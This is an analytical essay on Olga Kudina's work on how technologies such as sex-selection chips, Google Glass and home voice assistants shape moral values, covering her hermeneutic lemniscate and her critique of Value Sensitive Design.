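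The discussion of freedom was the most complex. Most participants described the Netherlands as a liberal country and approved of that. Matthias and Hendriks contrasted the chip with assisted dying, which they saw as a decision about one's own life. Parents who choose a child's sex decide for someone who does not exist yet and cannot object, so both men doubted that the usual respect for individual choice applied. Paul, who did not make this distinction, would not use the chip himself but thought that people who considered it important should have the chance. Lucy was reluctant to forbid the chip but ended up opposing it, because she wanted parents to have as little choice as possible about the child they get.

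Kudina takes this as evidence that the participants redefined the scope of liberalism when they thought about the chip. They did work out where they stood as they talked, which a collection of comments could not have shown. But the principle that Matthias and Hendriks reached, that freedom to run one's own life does not include deciding for others, is old in liberal thought. They may have held it all along and never had to apply it to the sex of a child. Like the study of Glass, the interviews took place at one moment, before anybody had used the technology.

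Hendriks told the only story in either study that covers a change over time. His parents were devout Christians with a dairy farm, and sex selection was already available for cattle. At first they refused it as "messing up God's plan". But male calves are of little use to a dairy farmer, and after the third in a row, Hendriks recalled with amusement, his parents began to think of trying it for one cow, and then for two.

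Kudina considers this an exceptionally clear example of people revising their values around a technology. Unlike the rest of her evidence, it describes people before and after they used the technology. But it is a son's second-hand and rather comic account, and it is about sex selection in cows. Hendriks does not say whether his parents came to believe that God's plan allowed sex selection, or still believed that it did not and used it because they needed the money. Their idea of what God wanted changed only if the first is true. Otherwise, they kept the same values and stopped living up to one of them.

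## The later book and the work on AI

In Kudina's interviews about the sex selection chip, people worked out what they thought about freedom and good parenthood, but there was little evidence that either value had changed for them. Kudina's 2023 book uses a wider concept, moral hermeneutics, that fits this evidence better. Hermeneutics is the philosophical study of interpretation, and moral hermeneutics is Kudina's name for how people form moral intuitions, make moral choices and sometimes change what they are committed to. Value dynamism becomes one possible result of this process, so someone who thinks hard about the chip and ends up with the same values has still taken part in it.

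Kudina keeps the thesis's central claim, that technologies help shape the values by which people judge them, and continues to study this through appropriation. The wider concept makes the theory easier to support, but partly by weakening its claims. A critic might well deny that Google Glass changed the meaning of privacy, but hardly anyone would deny that people use their moral beliefs to interpret new devices.

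Kudina doesn't always separate moral hermeneutics from its results. At one point she asks how people can deal responsibly with "technologically-induced moral hermeneutics", as though technology causes it. But if moral hermeneutics is how people reach moral judgements in general, it happens with or without new technology, and only some of its results need a response.

Kudina uses one of the book's new examples, contact-tracing apps, to argue that the values at stake in a technology have several sources. Developers built in privacy protections, perhaps because people in Western countries had bad experiences with digital technologies and the companies behind them. But the apps worked only for people who had a smartphone and could use it, so inclusion was also at stake. Kudina also cites 2020 research on citizen participation by Verbeek and colleagues as evidence that too much emphasis on privacy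 tends to compromise solidarity, which users also valued. Someone who examined only the app would have noticed the privacy protections but could easily have missed these other values. Kudina therefore wanted a model of interpretation that included people, technologies and the surrounding society.

### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Kudina combines two older accounts of interpretation to form her hermeneutic lemniscate. A lemniscate is a curve shaped like a sideways figure eight.

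The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that people cannot understand anything without prior judgements of every kind, including moral ones, which he called prejudices. When something does not fit these judgements, people revise them and approach the next thing with the revised version. Gadamer called this endless movement between the interpreter and the world the hermeneutic circle.

Kudina objects that the circle has no place for technology. On Gadamer's account, someone listening to a song is in a kind of dialogue with the artist. But someone who plays the song through a smart speaker with a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, must first phrase the request in a way the assistant can process and say it clearly in a fairly quiet room. Kudina notes that Gadamer was writing mainly about texts. Even there he could have considered the medium, since a printed book also affects how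 people read.

Ihde included technology in his material hermeneutics, in which people interpret the world through instruments such as the thermometer. Both the body that senses and moves and the body that culture and experience have formed contribute to the interpretation. Kudina objects that the arrow in Ihde's diagram runs only from the person to the technology and the world. The diagram therefore does not show how people who have learned something through an instrument bring a different understanding to it the next time they use it. Verbeek added that people and their world shape each other, but according to Kudina he did not explain how.

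Some of her evidence for this complaint concerns a different problem, faulty speech recognition, which a better diagram would not fix. She points out that voice assistants often fail to process the speech of people who have had a stroke or oral cancer, and of people with foreign accents. But non-native speakers who change how they talk so that the assistant will understand them are a good example of the return path that Kudina says is missing.

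The lemniscate combines Gadamer's return path with Ihde's instruments. The person is on the left, the technology is at the crossing in the middle, and the sociocultural world is on the right. Kudina illustrates it with someone who asks a voice assistant for the local news:

1. On the upper left curve, the person draws on what they already know, says the word that activates the assistant, and names a news station.
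2. On the lower right curve, the assistant combines the request with its default settings, such as the user's location, and with its databases.
3. On the upper right curve, the news item supplies particular messages about the world for the assistant to pass on.
4. On the lower left curve, the news reaches the listener in a certain voice, often female by default, with a chatty or formal manner and over a good or bad connection.

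The listener now understands the world, and perhaps the assistant, slightly differently, and starts from that understanding next time. Kudina imagines parents who let an assistant tell their child bedtime stories, then take it out of the child's bedroom after a news report about privacy or a few malfunctions.

She insists that the two loops are one continuous movement. The technology's middle position does not make it more important than the person or the world, and a researcher can start anywhere. For example, someone asking why households in Asia might adopt voice assistants faster than those in Europe would start with the culture.

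It is uncertain whether the lemniscate was already in the thesis. Kudina does not mention it in the abstract. In the book she calls it a novel account and notes that much of the chapter had appeared as a journal article in 2021. That same year, in *Alexa, define empowerment*, Kudina and Coeckelbergh summarised her approach to appropriation, describing a back-and-forth between people, technologies and the world around them, and cited a 2019 work that is very probably the thesis. So the thesis probably contained the main idea, whether or not she had yet drawn it as a figure eight.

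### Explanation or description

Kudina says the lemniscate can explain the interpretation behind changes in values. It gives researchers a useful list of places to look, but an explanation should also help them understand why a meaning changed in one case and not in another. Suppose three couples hear the same report about voice assistants. One removes the device from their child's bedroom, another leaves it there, and the third buys another one. The lemniscate is consistent with all three decisions.

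According to Kudina, people reconsider what a technology means to them when the existing meaning no longer fits their situation, for instance because they have learned something new about the technology or started using it differently. However, it is hard to tell that a meaning no longer fits except by seeing people begin to revise it. Unless researchers can identify a bad fit independently, this condition only redescribes the change in meaning.

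Kudina seems to want something more specific. She proposes looking for patterns in how culture contributes to moral interpretation, comparable to the types of value change in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, her 2022 article with van de Poel. She also suggests computer simulations in which many agents interact. Programming such a simulation would require a rule for when an agent revises a value and when it keeps it, which the lemniscate does not provide.

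### Voice assistants at home

Kudina's interviews with owners of voice assistants are a better test of her ideas than the earlier case studies, because the participants were living with the technology. In 2019 she interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 19 to 62, using the same method as in the study of the sex selection chip. Most had Amazon's Alexa, often on several devices, and one had Google Home. She and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wanted to know how people give these devices meaning at home, and whether they can change the meanings the design suggests.

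Coeckelbergh contributed the idea of technoperformances. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of words depends on how people use them, and applies it to devices. A voice assistant "choreographs" its users by requiring short, clear commands, but users can also improvise. The idea complements Kudina's concept of appropriation, which covers a longer process than any single performance. Kudina and Coeckelbergh also use value dynamism directly, so the study clearly continues the thesis.

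The three main themes were privacy, power and knowledge. Participants often did not know that the microphone has to stay on to detect the wake word, or that the company keeps recordings its employees may review. They distrusted the devices but found them too convenient to give up. One participant, Gwyneth, was listening to the news on her smart speaker when she heard that a smart speaker had recorded a conversation in someone's home. "It just felt very odd," she said. Her experience fits the figure eight, because what she learned about the world through the device changed how she saw the device.

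Keira's family owned five voice assistants. Her parents thought they had nothing to hide. Keira thought her own questions to Alexa were too silly to be worth protecting and that the benefits outweighed the risk. Joanne's twelve-year-old sister used an assistant to turn on the lights and hear bedtime stories, and was frightened when she realised that somebody might be listening.

Kudina and Coeckelbergh conclude that privacy had a "knowledge dimension" for these users, beyond the protection of information. The distinction is less sharp than they make it. People who do not know what happens to their recordings are worried, at least in part, that they have lost control of their information, and control over information is the familiar definition of privacy. Keira seems to have meant the same thing by privacy as before but given it less weight. Joanne's sister may have discovered an expectation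 she already had. Kudina includes both effects in value dynamism, but neither gives privacy a new meaning.

The authors also argue that users can intervene in the power structures that a technology suggests. In the book, Kudina describes Project Alias, a cover for smart speakers that feeds them white noise until the owner says a word they have chosen. Other owners unplug the speaker at certain times of day. She takes this as evidence that people don't have to either accept the privacy risks or give up the device. But these remedies only limit when the speaker can listen. Once the owner activates it, the company handles the recording as before.

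Kudina makes a stronger claim about communication. She argues that voice assistants put the value of good and meaningful communication at stake, and that people may revise it as they use them. She draws on other researchers' studies:

- Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that non-native speakers tended to treat an assistant's errors as failings in their own English, and planned their sentences accordingly.
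- Burton and Gaskin found in 2019 that adults became frustrated and anxious with their assistants. But barking orders at a device did not make them less polite to other people.
- Wiederhold concluded in 2018 that children who use voice assistants learn to expect immediate answers and entertainment.

Burton and Gaskin's finding counts against Kudina's claim as it applies to adults, because the adults apparently kept one standard for people and another for machines. Children are a better case for the claim, since their habits are less settled, but a habit is not a value, and a child who grows used to giving orders may later learn that it is rude to give them to people. To find out whether children's values change, researchers would have to follow them as they grew up and ask them what they thought good conversation was.

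Amazon responded to the worry about manners in 2018 by piloting a children's version of its speaker that encouraged words such as "please". Kudina asks whether parents should leave the teaching of politeness to a device, even if it can do the job. She raises a similar concern about female voices. A 2019 report for UNESCO warned that assistants which sound like women and tolerate abuse reinforce gender bias, and designers have since developed a genderless voice called Q.

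### Other research on AI

Kudina's interest in AI began with voice assistants during her doctorate. In an interview with the university's open-access publisher, she recalled noticing their influence on how small children speak and on norms of parenting. The problem of unrecognised speech also led to *Towards Inclusive Automatic Speech Recognition*, which she published in 2023 with Siyuan Feng, Bence Mark Halpern and Odette Scharenborg.

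Kudina's *Co-designing Diagnosis* is about the responsible use of machine-learning systems that help doctors make a diagnosis. *Speak, Memory* is a postphenomenological analysis of how people make memories on social networks that run on algorithms, so it stays close to the approach of her thesis. TU Delft's *O. (Olya) Kudina* page also lists *A Sociotechnical System Perspective on AI* (2024), which she wrote with van de Poel. A sociotechnical system consists of people and institutions as well as machines, so it is a broader unit of analysis than the single device and its user with which the thesis began.

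She has also worked on projects with the Dutch police, and on AI in mental health care with the Rotterdam hospital Erasmus MC. At Delft she co-directs the AI DeMoS Lab, where she leads work on how AI could support democratic practices. In her thesis she asked how technologies affect values, whereas the lab starts with a value, democracy, and looks for technologies that could serve it. If she is right about value dynamism, such technologies might also change what people expect of democracy.

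### Designing for values that may change

Kudina's practical conclusion is mainly for designers. Her target is Value Sensitive Design, an influential method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for building ethical values into technology from the start. Designers are supposed to repeat its three parts and adjust each in light of the others. In the conceptual part, they identify the people a technology will affect, the values at stake and any conflicts between them. In the empirical part, they study how those values work out in practice and which takes priority. In the technical part, they build a system that supports those values.

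Friedman and Peter Kahn listed twelve values for designers to consider, including privacy, trust, autonomy, calmness and environmental sustainability. Friedman and colleagues later added courtesy. They describe the list as open to revision but maintain that its values have a special claim on resources in the design process. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that the list reflects the culture of the computing community that produced it, and that designers who begin with it are less likely to discover what else people value. Borning and Muller argued in 2012 that designers should find out from the people concerned what they value.

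Kudina agrees, but adds that designers who ask people about their values may still make a mistake if they treat the answers as fixed, because people will continue to work out what a value means once they use the product. She and Marianne Boenink had criticised the same tendency in 2020, in *Values in Responsible Research and Innovation*. They argued against treating values as ready-made things that exist apart from the practices in which they matter. Value Sensitive Design, for example, usually treats privacy as control over information, which designers protect by asking for consent, but a consent form would have done little for the people who disliked talking to someone wearing Google Glass.

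Kudina would keep the method, but she proposes that designers add studies of appropriation to its conceptual and empirical parts and examine what they themselves mean by a value. She would leave this to the designers rather than put an ethicist on the team, although she later concedes that a philosopher might have to be involved in some way. The designers would need training and a lot of time. They would still face trade-offs between values, and would have to decide case by case whether the extra knowledge was worth the effort.

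A designer could reply that they cannot wait for people to finish interpreting a product. Somebody has to decide whether a camera's recording light can be switched off, whatever privacy may mean in ten years. Kudina accepts that concrete design choices require concrete definitions of values. The designer could add that a list of values protects people whom a small study might overlook. If all seven or eight participants have smartphones, they may never mention people who don't, but designers using Friedman and Kahn's list would still have to consider "universal usability" because it is on the list.

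Studying appropriation does not by itself avoid the entity trap either. When designers turn their interview results into requirements, they fix the values again, though with better information. To take changing values seriously, they would also have to be able to revise the product. Kudina moves in this direction in her interview with the Delft publisher, where she speaks of making technologies adaptable to people's changing values. Much depends on who adapts them. A company that can update a smart speaker after selling it could respond to its customers' new understanding of privacy, but could also use the update to collect more of their recordings.
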